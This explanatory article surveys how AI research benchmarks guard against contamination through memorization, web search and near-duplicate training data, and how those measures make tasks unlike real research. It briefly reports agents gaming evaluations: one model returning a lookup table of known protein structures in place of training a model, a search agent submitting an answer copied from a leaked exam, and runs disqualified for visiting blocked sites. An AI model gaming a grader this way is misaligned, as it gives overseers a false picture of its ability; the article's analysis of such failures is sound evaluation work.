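# How Contamination-Proof Machine Learning Research Tasks Depart from Real Research

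## What contamination-proof research tasks are and what makes them artificial

AI companies, government institutes and universities try to measure how well AI systems can do machine learning research, the work of designing, training and analysing models. They usually give a research task to an agent, a language model that runs in a loop with tools such as a terminal, a code editor or web search, and score the result. The score means little if the agent already had the answer. A contamination-proof research task is designed so that its solution appears in no public source. Task makers only partly achieve this, and the measures they take also remove parts of ordinary research.

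### A score that memory could have produced

Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, built an agent on Claude Opus 4.1, a 2025 model from Anthropic, to analyse circuits. A circuit is a small set of a neural network's components that together produce one behaviour, and the agent had to run experiments on each component and explain what it does. A second model, GPT-5, scored the agent by comparing its explanations with those in six circuit analyses already published by human researchers, and the agent looked competitive. The researchers then asked Claude to describe one of these circuits without running any experiments. The small language model GPT-2 uses this circuit to identify who receives an object in a sentence about two people. Claude listed the components from memory, including their layer and position numbers and the function of each.

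The transcripts had contained few signs that Claude recognised the task. It never mentioned this during the analysis, most of its explanations avoided the original paper's vocabulary, and its answers contained mistakes even though it knew the published answers.

The agent relied on its evidence as well as its memory. When Haklay and colleagues mixed the experimental results with a shuffled copy, the agent's score fell steeply once the shuffled share passed 70%. At lower shares the score hardly changed, either because Claude was filling the gaps from memory or because the real pattern was still visible through the noise.

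A more recent paper, *ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026), leaves the same doubt. It asked agents to rebuild published biological AI tools without internet access, including ProteinMPNN, a 2022 tool that designs protein sequences to fit a given backbone. With only the paper's abstract, the training data and 12 hours on one graphics processor (GPU), Claude Opus 5 produced tools that averaged 101% of the released tool's score. A judge model found signs of recalled implementation details in 17 of the 24 ProteinMPNN attempts, counting all four agents and the runs that included the full paper, against 3 of 24 for a tool whose code has never been public. *ReproBAIT* calls this moderate evidence of memorization and leaves open how much of the score it explains. An evaluator therefore can't tell from the score whether an agent could have found the method without recalling it.

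### Three routes to the answer

Contamination is a system's access to a task's solution, through its training data or through search during the test. In *Benchmark Contamination*, Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026) count prior access as contamination only when it lets the system reach the score without using the ability that the evaluator claims to measure. Giving an agent a paper and testing whether it can implement the method is therefore not contamination.

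The simplest route to contamination is training data that contains the solution. Keeping a test private only partly prevents this, because one built from public documents is compromised from the start. Research tasks are especially exposed. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, rates the risk highest for benchmarks of reproduction and discovery, because their targets come from published papers that models have very likely trained on. One way to check for contamination is to ask a model for the answer before showing it any data. When *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) gave models only a description of a formula's input and output variables, GPT-5.5 recalled a published formula for gravity that matched the reference score.

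Exposure does not always raise scores. *FIRE-Bench* (2026) tests whether agents can rediscover published findings. It compares tasks of similar difficulty from before and after each model's knowledge cutoff and reports no strong sign of contamination. Agents in this benchmark still have to write and run code and draw conclusions from the output. The comparison is coarse because the samples are small and the cutoff dates are approximate.

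An agent with web access can also find the solution during the test. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) grades such finds by severity, from a search result that exposes the benchmark's name or a question identifier, to a page with the source text behind the question, to a page with the answer itself. Sometimes the agent can find the answer without the web, because it is in the test environment, for instance in a version history that includes the later fix. Angulo and colleagues stress that this kind of contamination is specific to a single run. The makers of a benchmark cannot rule it out in advance for every user, so each evaluator has to read the transcripts.

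The remaining way a task can be contaminated is through close relatives of its solution in the training data. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the published training data of the model Olmo 3 for "twins" of test problems, meaning problems that are worded differently but share the same core, so that learning to solve one is enough to solve the other. They found at least one twin for every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming exercises, and for 76% of the problems in a set from the CodeForces programming contests. Standard filters compare strings of text and miss nearly all of these twins; the best single filter removed 6.5% of those for CodeForces.

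Training on twins can raise benchmark scores. When Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on reworded versions of half the puzzles in a reasoning benchmark, accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on both that half and the half it had not seen. Accuracy on a related benchmark did not improve, but this is a weak control because Olmo 3 scored near chance on it to begin with. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) offers the intuition that a model may have to reason about a problem after seeing three of its kind, but can complete it from a learned pattern after seeing 10,000.

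An evaluator could in principle find and delete the twins of a programming exercise, but for a research task there is no obvious place to stop deleting. Spiesberger and colleagues count a training item as a twin if, among other things, it supplies the insight needed to solve the test problem, and much of the purpose of research papers is to supply insights for later problems. Someone who devises a better way to fine-tune a model has read about earlier ways and why several of them failed. A model trained without that literature would be a beginner, and its score would not show what the real model can do. Haklay and colleagues ran into a mild form of this problem when Claude guessed an algorithm close to the published one for another of their circuits. Claude gave no sign of knowing the paper, and a human specialist might well have made the same guess.

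Angulo and colleagues ask evaluators to change a problem's surface details (names, numbers, irrelevant clauses) and report how much the score changes. They set no threshold for how much familiarity is too much. Changing surface details suits a word problem, but the equivalent for a research question is much less clear.

### Four ways to keep the solution out

Task makers have four main ways to avoid contamination.

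- They can invent the problem, as in the "parallel world" tasks of *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, where the law to find has structure that the published formula lacks.
- They can withhold the method of a recent paper, as Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026), in *ResearchGym*, did when they cut the central method out of five papers from 2025 and left the data and the older methods in place.
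- They can restrict reading by date and address; Garikaparthi and colleagues also limited web search to material from before October 2024 and blocked 160 addresses connected with the papers.
- They can use unpublished real work, as in the shadow evaluations of *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), where the authors of an unpublished paper grade an agent's attempt at their question.

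Each of these closes some routes and leaves others open, which is why makers often combine them.

| Way of avoiding contamination | Solution in the training data | Solution found by search | Close relatives learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invent the problem | Closed while the task stays private | Closed while the task stays private | Narrower, the stranger the problem |
| Withhold a recent paper's method | Closed only for models trained before the paper appeared | Open | Open |
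| Restrict reading by date and address | Open | Closed as far as the blocks hold | Open |
| Use unpublished real work | Closed until publication | Closed until publication | Open |

Whichever way they choose, the makers need something to score against. The baseline is the existing method that comes with a task, and the agent has to beat its score. The reference solution is a working solution that the makers keep hidden from the agent. The grader is the program or person that scores the agent's result. The makers can also use these to test the task before any agent sees it. *Tencent WorkBuddy Bench* (2026), a set of tasks for coding agents, includes a task only if the untouched starting files score at most 0.3 and at least one reference solution scores the full 1.0. The first check excludes tasks that are already partly solved, and the second excludes tasks that may have no solution the grader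 would accept.

The same benchmark shows how limited a claim of contamination resistance can be. The Tencent team built many of its tasks from real commits, which are recorded changes to a code base, and rewrote each as a short request in the voice of a colleague. The team claims only that a web search for the original discussion will therefore not turn up the prompt. They write that a model may have seen the original code change during training, and that later models may train on everything they publish, including the hidden tests and reference solutions. They plan to refresh the tasks periodically. Of the benchmark's 80 software engineering tasks, 34 are based on a real commit and 46 have no original code behind them, so exposure varies from task to task.

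Few evaluators explain their position this carefully. Angulo and colleagues had two outside coders examine system cards, benchmark papers and third-party evaluations, and found that only 5% of 38 documents fully reported how they dealt with test items in the training data. When a developer keeps a model's training data secret, an outside evaluator can often report only that contamination is unknown.

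### The trade against representativeness

Representativeness is how well performance on the tasks predicts performance on a specified body of real research work. The body of work must be specified because research varies so much. A task could represent the daily work of engineers who speed up training code but poorly represent the work of someone looking for a new architecture.

A contaminated task measures memory, which is the wrong thing, and a clean task may also measure the wrong thing if its makers kept it clean by leaving out most of what researchers do. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* criticizes current evaluations on these grounds, since many use narrow tasks with checkable answers and so exclude open-ended research. Remembering the solution generally raises an agent's score. Leaving out the hard parts of research also raises it, but removing the background knowledge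 and reading that an agent would have on a real project can lower it, so a clean task's score may be too high or too low.

### Artificiality from scoring and budgets

Much of what looks artificial in these tasks comes from automatic scoring and limited budgets, not from preventing contamination. Automatic scoring needs a result that a program can check, and limited budgets rule out long and expensive experiments. Both tend to accompany contamination-proofing for practical reasons, so it is easy to attribute the effects of one to another. Designers who cut off the internet to stop searches must put everything the agent needs inside the environment, which favours small, self-contained tasks. Designers who hold a secret reference solution also have a number to score against.

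The ReproBAIT tasks help show that some artificial features do not come from contamination-proofing, because the tasks are artificial even though their makers could not rule out contamination for the public tools. One artificial feature is the limited computing budget. For RFdiffusion3, a complex tool that generates protein structures, Muthupandiyan and colleagues ran the tool's original training code for the same 12 hours and on the same kind of GPU that agents get, and it scored zero. An agent that fails this task may simply have lacked time. The scoring is also artificial, since GPT-5.6 Sol averaged about 100% of the released tool's score on this task by returning a lookup table of known protein structures when it should have trained a model. Inventing a new protein tool or hiding the old one would have fixed neither problem.

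*FrontierScience*, a benchmark from OpenAI, offers another way to separate the effects of preventing contamination from those of scoring. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) commissioned new problems for both of its parts, so the rule against contamination is much the same throughout. One part has short answers that a program can check, and the other has research sub-problems that a model grades against a list of criteria. Wang and colleagues remark that requiring checkable answers often makes problems less open-ended. Scoring, rather than secrecy, also tilted the short-answer part towards physics and chemistry over biology, because those fields yield numbers and formulas more readily. GPT-5.2, the best model at the time, scored 77% on the short answers and 25% on the research problems. Novelty alone cannot explain this gap, but it does not isolate the effect of scoring, because the parts also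 differ in difficulty and subject matter.

Shadow evaluations show that an evaluator can also avoid contamination without automatic scoring or a small budget, though at greater expense. They use unpublished work and human expert graders, and in the first two cases the agents had six days and thousands of dollars of computing.

### The stages of a research project

Judging what a task leaves out requires a list of what research includes. A machine learning project passes through roughly these stages, often more than once and seldom in a tidy order:

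1. Choosing a question that is worth the effort and that the available people, data and computing could answer.
2. Reading, to learn what others have tried and whether someone has already answered the question.
3. Designing experiments whose results would change the researcher's mind, including the comparisons and the measure of success.
4. Building: writing the code, preparing the data, training the models and fixing what breaks.
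5. Interpreting the results, which includes suspecting a good number that came from a bug.
6. Abandoning the idea or continuing with it, usually before the evidence is conclusive.
7. Writing up the work so that other researchers can check it and use it.

ReproBAIT gave agents the question, the data and the measure of success, which left them some design work and a lot of building. Even when a task includes a stage of research, that stage may not affect the score. The circuit agent of Haklay and colleagues designed its own experiments, with about 14 tool calls for each component, and revised its hypotheses as results came in. A simpler system that received a fixed set of results and answered in one pass scored about as well. The grader compared only the final explanations with the published ones, so agents got no credit for the quality of their investigation itself.

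## Deciding what the agent may read and look up

Contamination-proofing restricts reading more directly than any other stage of research, because the papers a researcher would read to learn what others have tried may also contain the answer to the task. Task makers have to decide how much of this literature an agent can access.

### Four levels of access

The strictest option is to cut off the network. The agent then cannot search for the solution, although it may still remember the solution or find it in the task's files. It also cannot check whether someone has already tried its idea, look up how a software library works, or download another model for comparison. The task's makers have to do any reading the project needs beforehand and include the results in the task.

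Task makers can restore part of the literature review by choosing a fixed library of papers, storing it with the task and keeping the network off. They can check that no paper contains the solution, but it is harder to decide whether one that comes close gives too much away. The agent still has to read and compare earlier work, but it doesn't have to find it. The selection also gives the agent a clue, because the useful method is probably related to something in the chosen papers. A researcher who runs a search has to work out which results are relevant and which are wrong.

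With filtered search, the agent writes its own queries and judges the results. A date cutoff removes pages published after a certain day, and a blocklist removes known copies of the solution. The solution can still leak if a page has no reliable date or a copy is at an address not on the blocklist. The agent loses access to recent literature, including papers unrelated to the solution. It may also lose current software documentation, although Garikaparthi and colleagues considered this risk and saw no case of it in their runs.

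An agent with open web access can read the literature as a researcher would, but it can also find any solution that is online, so this access suits only problems whose solutions are unpublished. The shadow evaluations in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* could allow web access because they used unpublished papers, though the agents' reference lists were short.

### Filtering the web

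ResearchGym, which withholds the central methods of five papers from 2025, shows how much work it takes to filter an agent's searches. Garikaparthi and colleagues wanted agents to have the resources of an individual researcher, so they provided web search and access to Semantic Scholar, a database for following citations and downloading papers; Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and datasets; and Kaggle, which also hosts datasets. They blocked 160 web addresses, about 32 for each paper. Only 57 of these were on arXiv, the site where researchers post preprints. The rest were mirrors and archives (31), official proceedings (21), author and project pages (19), code pages on GitHub (16) and academic aggregators (16).

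The paper's main text gives the search cutoff as October 2024, but the appendix gives the search tool's setting as 31 December 2024. Drafts of two of the five papers went online on 21 and 23 October 2024, so under the December setting the date filter would let both through, and only the blocklist would keep them from the agent.

The date filter was also specific to one search tool. Garikaparthi and colleagues describe no such limit for Semantic Scholar. They also tested Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which can block web addresses but has no date filter, so those runs relied on the blocklist alone.

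A blocklist can be much narrower when there is less to keep from the agent. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) asks agents to replicate 20 machine learning papers from a 2024 conference by writing all the code themselves. The agents receive the paper, so only the code has to be withheld. Each paper's blocklist contains the authors' code repository and any other replication online. Agents may read everything else on the web.

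Starace and colleagues enforced this rule after the runs. A program searched the agents' logs for blocked addresses, a person reviewed the matches, and any run with a confirmed violation scored zero. They disqualified 10 of 646 runs, about 1.5%. The true violation rate may be higher, because the program could find only addresses on the list and would miss a copy of the code hosted elsewhere.

PaperBench can leave the web this open because it does not test whether an agent can think of the method. ResearchGym does, so a blog post explaining the idea would compromise the test as much as the code would.

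### How often search finds the answer

In *Search-Time Data Contamination*, Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) at the data company Scale AI directly measured leaks through search. They tested three of Perplexity's search agents on three public question sets: Humanity's Last Exam, which has 2,500 difficult questions from experts in many fields; SimpleQA, which asks for short facts; and GPQA, which has hard science questions. They logged every source that an agent retrieved and searched the logs for fixed strings that identified a copy of the question set on Hugging Face.

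The agents retrieved such copies for about 3.4% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, about 1% in SimpleQA and between 1.9% and 4.2% in GPQA. In one transcript, the agent worked out an answer, found a different one in an uploaded copy of the exam, and submitted the uploaded answer.

On Humanity's Last Exam, one agent's accuracy was more than 10 points higher on the leaked questions than on the others, and another's was 20 points higher. The leaked questions could have been easier, so Han and colleagues reran them with Hugging Face blocked, and accuracy on them fell by about 15%. If this means percentage points, the leak added only about half a point to the score on the full exam, because few questions were affected, though that can still change the order of two closely matched models.

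Han and colleagues also tried a filter that limited search to pages dated before the day each question set came out. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA were lower than with unrestricted search, which suggests that later pages had been helping. But the filter relies on each page's stated date, so it can let through undated pages that contain the answer and remove harmless older pages. Part of the drop may therefore come from losing useful background material.

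Han and colleagues probably missed many leaks, because they looked for copies on only one site. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* instead compared the text of the retrieved pages with the questions and used a judge model to check the pages for answers. On MedMCQA, an older set of medical exam questions that many websites reproduce, the paper's main test agent retrieved the answers to nearly a quarter of the questions. Google's Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 questions sampled from another medical exam.

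Even so, cutting off search removes far more than leaks. On 149 medical questions from Humanity's Last Exam, the main agent scored 15% without search and 25% with it, while the paper puts the inflation from leaks at no more than 4%. Han and colleagues also found that turning search off lowered their agents' accuracy much more than blocking Hugging Face did, except on GPQA, where search made little difference.

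Leak rates for exam questions are a poor guide to leak rates for research tasks. An exam question circulates in the same words on many sites, so it is easy to find and to detect, but the solution to a research task may appear online as a paper, a program, a talk or a paragraph in someone else's survey, worded differently in each.

*Agent2World* (2025) checks for contamination in tasks where the answer is a program. Its agents write code that describes how a small simulated world behaves, and one of them can search the web. After the runs, the researchers compared all the text this agent had retrieved with the reference solutions and counted any shared sequence of ten words or symbols as contamination. They found none in 32 tasks from one benchmark and 18 from another.

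This makes direct copying from those pages unlikely. An idea could still leak, because a page can explain a method in prose without sharing ten consecutive words with the code that implements it. To detect that in a research task, someone who knows the reference solution would have to read what the agent retrieved, or have a judge model read it.

### What the model has already read

An agent without network access can still draw on the many papers in its model's training data. The model cannot set this knowledge aside on request, because it is spread across the same parameters the model uses to write code and reason about experiments. The evaluator cannot inspect this knowledge, which covers well-known papers better than obscure ones and includes nothing published after the training data ends.

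A search in the transcript does not prove that the agent learned the answer from that search. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) tests search agents on facts from the previous 90 days, which models are unlikely to have seen in training. The Decoder's *AI search agents often confirm what they already know* reports that every model scored below 2% on these questions without tools. With tools, the models scored about 25 to 40 points lower than on BrowseComp, an older test of the same kind. Human testers took about as long on both tests and solved a similar number of tasks. The Decoder concludes that the models had been using search on the older test to confirm answers they already remembered.

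Knowledge from training is also the reason that a date cutoff on search can fail completely. Let *P* be the day when the solution first became public in any form, *T* the end of the model's training data and *S* the search cutoff. Dates alone keep the solution from the agent only if

*P* > *T* and *P* > *S*.

Moving the search cutoff back changes *S* but not *T*. If the training data are newer than the solution, the agent may have learned the solution in training, however old its search results are.

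Garikaparthi and colleagues chose their papers with training cutoffs in mind. GPT-5, the model in their main experiments, has a stated cutoff of 30 September 2024, three weeks before the earliest draft appeared. They also ran Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2-Codex but give no training cutoff for either. Both models came out in late 2025, after all five papers were online. The last paper appeared in June 2025, so a model whose training data run past that month could have seen all five.

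The search logs of the newer model and GPT-5 both contain no material from after the cutoff and no visits to blocked pages. An evaluator who checks only the logs would pass both runs, even though the newer model may have trained on the withheld method.

### What agents did with their access

ResearchGym's agents were prompted to survey the literature with the search tool before settling on an idea, and encouraged to look for inspiration in related work. Garikaparthi and colleagues report that the agents rarely did so. They typically adopted an approach early, often one visible in the baseline code, and then made small changes to it.

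As a result, their methods had different names but were much alike. Garikaparthi and colleagues examined more than 20 runs on the continual learning task, in which a model must learn new tasks without forgetting earlier ones. Every run combined LoRA, which adapts a large model by training small added matrices, with a penalty for changing parameters that mattered to earlier tasks. In the task on searching images with text and text with images, every method minimized entropy, which means adjusting the model so that its predictions become more confident. Four of the five methods for explaining predictions about time series were variants of one existing technique.

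Garikaparthi and colleagues find this convergence notable because, they say, the task descriptions left the approach open, but at least two of the descriptions they print suggested one. The continual learning description advises the agent to use techniques based on or inspired by LoRA. In the reinforcement learning task, four of five methods favoured experiences at "critical decision boundaries", a phrase the task description uses in suggesting which experiences matter most. The agents in these two tasks were following the descriptions' suggestions, though they may also have been poor at generating varied ideas.

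The convergence is therefore weak evidence about whether more reading would have produced more varied ideas. An agent that surveyed the literature on continual learning might well have chosen LoRA anyway, since several strong methods use it. The finding that agents seldom searched is firmer, because the prompt included an explicit request to search. It applies to agents from 2025, and later ones may search more.

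### Scores that are too low or too high

An agent that cannot read earlier papers may spend its budget reinventing a known method or trying an approach that those papers have shown to fail. Its score would then be lower than in a real project, by an amount that depends on how well it could have used the papers.

In a ResearchGym experiment, Garikaparthi and colleagues gave the agent a short description of the withheld method's central idea, without code or settings. A literature search could hardly have found anything more useful. On the continual learning task, the agent reached 78.5% accuracy with this hint, compared with 80.4% in the best run without it and 88.0% in the original paper. On the reinforcement learning task, the agent understood the idea, which was to train a model that generates artificial experience, but its generator never produced any. The hint seemed more useful in a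 task on splitting materials science text into units for a language model. There the agent completed both main parts, which no run without the hint had done, though its results stayed below the baselines.

Garikaparthi and colleagues conclude that these agents had more trouble carrying out ideas than finding them. The evidence is thin, because each task had only one run with a hint and some of those runs ended before the agent had finished. If the conclusion is right, a ban on reading would have made little difference to these agents, because they could not build the best known method even when it was described to them. A ban should hold back a more capable agent more, because that agent could reliably implement the useful methods it read about. The same sealed task could therefore underestimate a strong agent by more than a weak one.

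A task without literature can also overstate an agent's research ability, because it removes several hard parts of research. The agent does not have to find the relevant papers among thousands, notice that a published result is unreliable, or establish that its own idea is new. The task's makers have already picked baselines that the agent can trust.

The one ResearchGym run that beat its withheld method shows how such work can go unscored. The task was to identify which parts of a time series led a model to its prediction. The agent's method explained why the model preferred its chosen class to the runner-up, whereas the usual approach explains only the chosen class. The agent did not search the web during this run. Garikaparthi and colleagues checked the literature afterwards and found two closely related methods from late 2025 and a 2022 paper built on a similar contrast between classes.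 They consider the agent's combination of steps new.

Perhaps it is, but the agent did nothing to establish this. A researcher who submitted the method to a conference would have to find the 2022 paper, explain the difference and probably run a comparison. None of this affected the score, because ResearchGym's grader measures only how good the explanations are. The researchers did the literature review themselves after the run.

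### A comparison that would separate the two errors

An evaluator could find out which error is larger by giving the same task to agents and to human researchers, each with and without a library. The human groups are necessary because evaluators usually use sealed-task scores to compare agents with people, and losing the library may not affect both equally. A person depends more on looking things up than a model does, because the model has memorized a great deal of literature.

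Suppose humans score 0.90 with a library and 0.50 without one, while agents score 0.60 and 0.55. The sealed task would put the agents slightly ahead, although they are far behind under normal working conditions. If the agents gained more from the library than the humans did, the sealed task would underestimate them relative to humans.

This design still doesn't test whether an agent can find papers, since the library already contains them. Adding a condition with ordinary web search would test that, provided the solution is not online. The evaluator would also need a human reviewer to judge whether each submission identifies and credits the work it builds on. If testing without literature had overstated an agent's ability, the agent would get a high score from the program and a low one from the reviewer.

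Neither ResearchGym nor the Scale AI study made this comparison. ResearchGym gave its agents search throughout the main experiments, so the runs cannot show how much search helped. The Scale AI study turned search on and off, but it used exam questions and had no human participants.

The agent half of the experiment would be affordable. In ResearchGym, repeated runs of the same task varied widely. On a scale where 1 is the withheld method's score, the standard deviation was between 0.39 and 0.50 on three of the five tasks. With a standard deviation of 0.4, an evaluator would need about 63 runs with the library and 63 without to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2. At ResearchGym's limit of $10 per run, model fees would come to about $1,260 per task, plus the cost of the GPUs.

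An evaluator could save more by grading code without running it, as a simplified version of PaperBench does, but Starace and colleagues found that scores on that version correlated only weakly with scores on the full benchmark. *What Makes AI Research Replicable?* (2025) used a small subset of the simplified version and stopped its agents after one hour. PaperBench supplies the paper that describes the method, so a library would matter less there than in a task that asks for a new method.

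The human half would cost far more. In PaperBench, people with doctoral training in machine learning worked on a paper for up to 48 hours. If human scores varied as much as the agents' scores, each condition would need 63 people working 48 hours each, or about 3,000 hours of expert work. A realistic study would have to use fewer people, so it could detect only a large difference.

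## Replacing real problems with invented domains and synthetic data

Blocklists and date cutoffs cannot remove what a model has already learned, so some task makers invent the problem instead. They may make up a domain, such as a programming language that exists nowhere else, or generate a synthetic dataset with a program or a model. Many tasks use both.

### How designers make an invented task

A designer chooses rules that the agent will not see, and a program generates data from them. The agent receives the data, sometimes with a partial description of the setting. The designer keeps the rules and a fresh batch of data for scoring.

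Suppose a designer invents a stream of 16 symbols. Each symbol copies the one seven places earlier, unless the symbol just before it is a star, in which case it copies the one three places earlier. At 10% of positions the program ignores this rule and picks one of the 16 symbols at random. The agent gets ten million symbols and has to train a network that predicts the next one. A random pick happens to match the rule one time in 16, so the share of positions that a perfect predictor would get right is

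0.90 + 0.10 / 16 ≈ 0.906.

The designer can score how well the agent exploits the rules by comparing its network's accuracy on fresh symbols with this limit of 90.6%. Or the designer can score whether the agent recovers the rules, by having it state them and testing the statement on streams where a nearly correct rule would make different predictions from the true one. The two scores can disagree, because a large network might reach 90% accuracy while the agent never works out where the pattern comes from. Another agent might find the rule by counting, write ten lines of code that apply it, and train no network. The designer has to decide in advance whether that counts as success.

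Knowing the best achievable score is an advantage. On most real datasets nobody knows it, so a researcher whose results stop improving can't tell whether the data or the method is the cause. The designer can also create a new task with very little effort by changing the distances and symbols, which helps if the first version leaks.

However, an agent can exploit the fact that someone chose the rules. Designers want tasks that an agent can solve in the time available, so they tend to pick short rules with few exceptions. An agent that assumes this can rule out many possibilities before it looks at the data. Someone who studies real speech recordings or sensor readings cannot count on the patterns being that simple.

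### What generated data leave out

Generated data are usually much cleaner than collected data. Each kind of mess that disappears takes some research decisions with it.

| What generated data usually lack | Decisions that disappear |
|---|---|
| Label errors | Whether to correct, discard or tolerate bad labels, and whether a low score reflects the labels or the method |
| Duplicates | How to split the data so that test items do not also appear in the training set |
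| Drift (the data change over time) | Which period to train on, and how long a result will hold |
| Unclear provenance | Whether to trust the data, given doubts about who collected them and what they left out |
| Effects that appear only at scale | How large an experiment has to be before its result is worth believing |

A designer can put some of this back. The random symbols in the example above act as label errors, and a program can easily insert duplicates or change the rules halfway through. But independent random errors do the least harm, because they tend to average out as the dataset grows. Human annotators often make systematic errors, such as repeatedly mistaking one category for another, and a network trained on their labels learns the same mistake. A designer can plant systematic errors too, but the agent is then looking for faults that someone chose, which is a narrower search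 than asking what might be wrong with a dataset from an unknown source.

Effects of scale are harder to restore because they appear only in large runs. Some methods that work in small experiments fail in production-size training runs, and a small generated dataset can't reveal this unless its designer already knows the cause.

Scores on clean data therefore tend to overstate research ability. A researcher who gets a surprisingly good result on real data should first check whether test items leaked into the training set, whereas on a clean task the data are unlikely to be the reason for such a result.

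### A compiler for an unfamiliar language

Anthropic used an invented programming language in tests of whether its models could automate AI research. Its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a document about the model and its safety tests, describes a task called "novel compiler". The model has to write a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run, for a new and "somewhat unusual" language. The model receives only a specification of the language and a set of test cases. It succeeds if the compiler handles 90% of the test cases correctly.

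Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 estimates that scoring 90% on the harder tests corresponds to 40 hours of expert human work. No model in either document reached that score.

| Model | Basic tests passed | Harder tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 75.6% | 8.33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.7% | 29.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 98.2% | 65.83% |

The figures for the two older models are averages over several runs. Anthropic does not say whether the Opus 4.6 figures are averages or the best run, but it reports the maximum score for most evaluations in this group. The jump from 29.7% to 65.83% may therefore overstate the improvement. Anthropic has since discontinued the suite containing this task because it was at or near saturation.

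The task does test some skills that research needs. The model has to read a formal description carefully, handle cases that the description covers only indirectly, and build a sizeable working program. The test cases are examples of a kind, since they show what the compiler should do with particular programs, although Anthropic's rationale says the model works "without external guidance or examples". The model can also use them to judge how close it is to finishing.

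The language is also the only new part of the task. Compilers are among the best documented kinds of program, and textbooks explain how to break code into words, work out its grammatical structure and generate instructions. A model that has learned this can apply the same plan to almost any language. Inventing a language keeps the exact solution out of the training data but leaves very similar solutions in. That is reasonable for a test of engineering, because human engineers rely on the same textbooks. It is weaker evidence about research, which is difficult partly because nobody has written down the plan.

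### Fictional laws and languages

Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CL-bench*, used invention on a much larger scale to test whether models can learn from material in the prompt. Experts wrote 500 bodies of material, called contexts, with 1,899 tasks based on them. The experts worked in three ways:

- They made things up, for example the legal system of a fictional country, complete with past cases, or a new programming language.
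- They altered real material, for example by changing historical events or mathematical definitions.
- They used obscure or very recent material, such as new product manuals.

One context contains the software manual for a fictional drone delivery company. A user asks for an urgent delivery of hazardous material and tells the model to skip the safety checks by using a function that does not exist. The model should refuse to use that function and write a safe plan with the functions in the manual. Google's Gemini 3 Pro refused, but its plan left out the delivery details and the mandatory request for airspace clearance. It failed the task because it met only two of the four criteria.

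To solve a task, a model must meet every criterion, and tasks have 16.6 criteria on average. GPT-5.1 did the grading, and human checkers agreed with more than 90% of a sample of its judgments. Ten models from 2025 solved 17.2% of the tasks on average, and GPT-5.1 was the best at 23.7%. The writing took about 20 hours per context, or roughly 10,000 hours in total, so inventing rich domains by hand takes a lot of expert labor.

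To check for contamination, Dou and colleagues removed the contexts from 1,000 randomly chosen tasks and gave GPT-5.1 only the questions. It solved 0.9% of them, which is strong evidence that a model cannot pass these tasks from memory alone. Any designer of invented tasks can run the same check.

This result does not rule out that memory helps. A model must meet every criterion to pass, so one that remembered half of the relevant facts would still score zero. Some of the facts are also real. For example, one criterion that Dou and colleagues print requires the production budget of a Star Wars film. Counting the individual criteria a model meets without the context would be a more sensitive test.

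The low score without context also does not show whether the tasks resemble real work. A model asked to look up numbers in a made-up telephone directory would score close to zero without the directory, yet the test would have almost nothing to do with research. Dou and colleagues call their tasks realistic because experienced experts wrote and reviewed them. That is a reason to expect some resemblance, but they did not measure it.

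A later analysis suggests that much of the difficulty lies in following local rules. In *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5.1, at a lower reasoning setting, met 76% of the criteria but passed only 22.55% of the tasks. They classified 55.4% of the criteria as tests of local rules, such as formats, edge cases and required labels, and 22.6% as clear tests of content. In one example, a model that finds a gap in an event log still fails if it does not print the exact warning phrase the context requires.

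The model could usually find these rules when told to look for them. The share of tasks GPT-5.1 passed rose to 28.14% when Zhong and colleagues had it list the rules, answer, check its answer against the list and repair it. Overlooking such a rule can matter a great deal in research, for example when the rule limits which data a researcher may use for training. Often, though, fixing the mistake takes only a few minutes of reformatting, and an all-or-nothing score counts both failures the same.

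The part of CL-bench closest to empirical research asks models to work out laws from data or reason within simulated environments. It makes up 199 of the 1,899 tasks, and models solved only about 11.8% of them on average. Dou and colleagues say this is because inferring a rule is harder than applying one. That explanation is plausible but incomplete. These tasks also had the longest inputs, averaging 16,700 tokens (short pieces of text) against 10,400 overall, and every model's scores fell as inputs grew longer. GPT-5.1 also solved 31.1% of the tasks based on experimental data, above its overall average, but scored much lower on those based on observational data.

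### Why unfamiliar tasks get lower scores

Researchers have long known that models do worse when a familiar task has unfamiliar rules. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), by Wu and colleagues, compared ordinary tasks with counterfactual versions, which keep the procedure but change an assumption. In base ten, for example, 15 + 17 is 32, while in base nine it is 33. *A Survey of Reasoning with Foundation Models* (2023) describes such a task as a function *f* that turns an input *x* into an output *y* in a world *w*:

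*y* = *f*<sub>*w*</sub>(*x*).

The counterfactual test changes only *w*. A model should still perform well in the new world if it has learned the general procedure, but not if it has learned only the usual answers.

Across 11 tasks, the 2023 models tested, including GPT-4, did substantially worse when the usual rules were changed, though mostly still better than chance. Wu and colleagues also asked a simple question about each changed rule to check whether the model had understood it. GPT-4 usually answered correctly but still did worse on the task, so misunderstanding the instructions cannot explain most of its drop in performance. Designers of invented domains could add a similar check.

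*EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) is a more recent version of the experiment that uses esoteric programming languages, which people design as jokes or puzzles. It contains 80 programming problems solvable in any language. The top models solved all 80 in Python and JavaScript. Sharma and Chopra then gave five models the same problems in five esoteric languages, with full documentation. Brainfuck programs use only eight commands to move along a row of memory cells and change their values. A Befunge-98 program is a grid of characters that the computer can read in several directions. In Whitespace, only spaces, tabs and line breaks have meaning.

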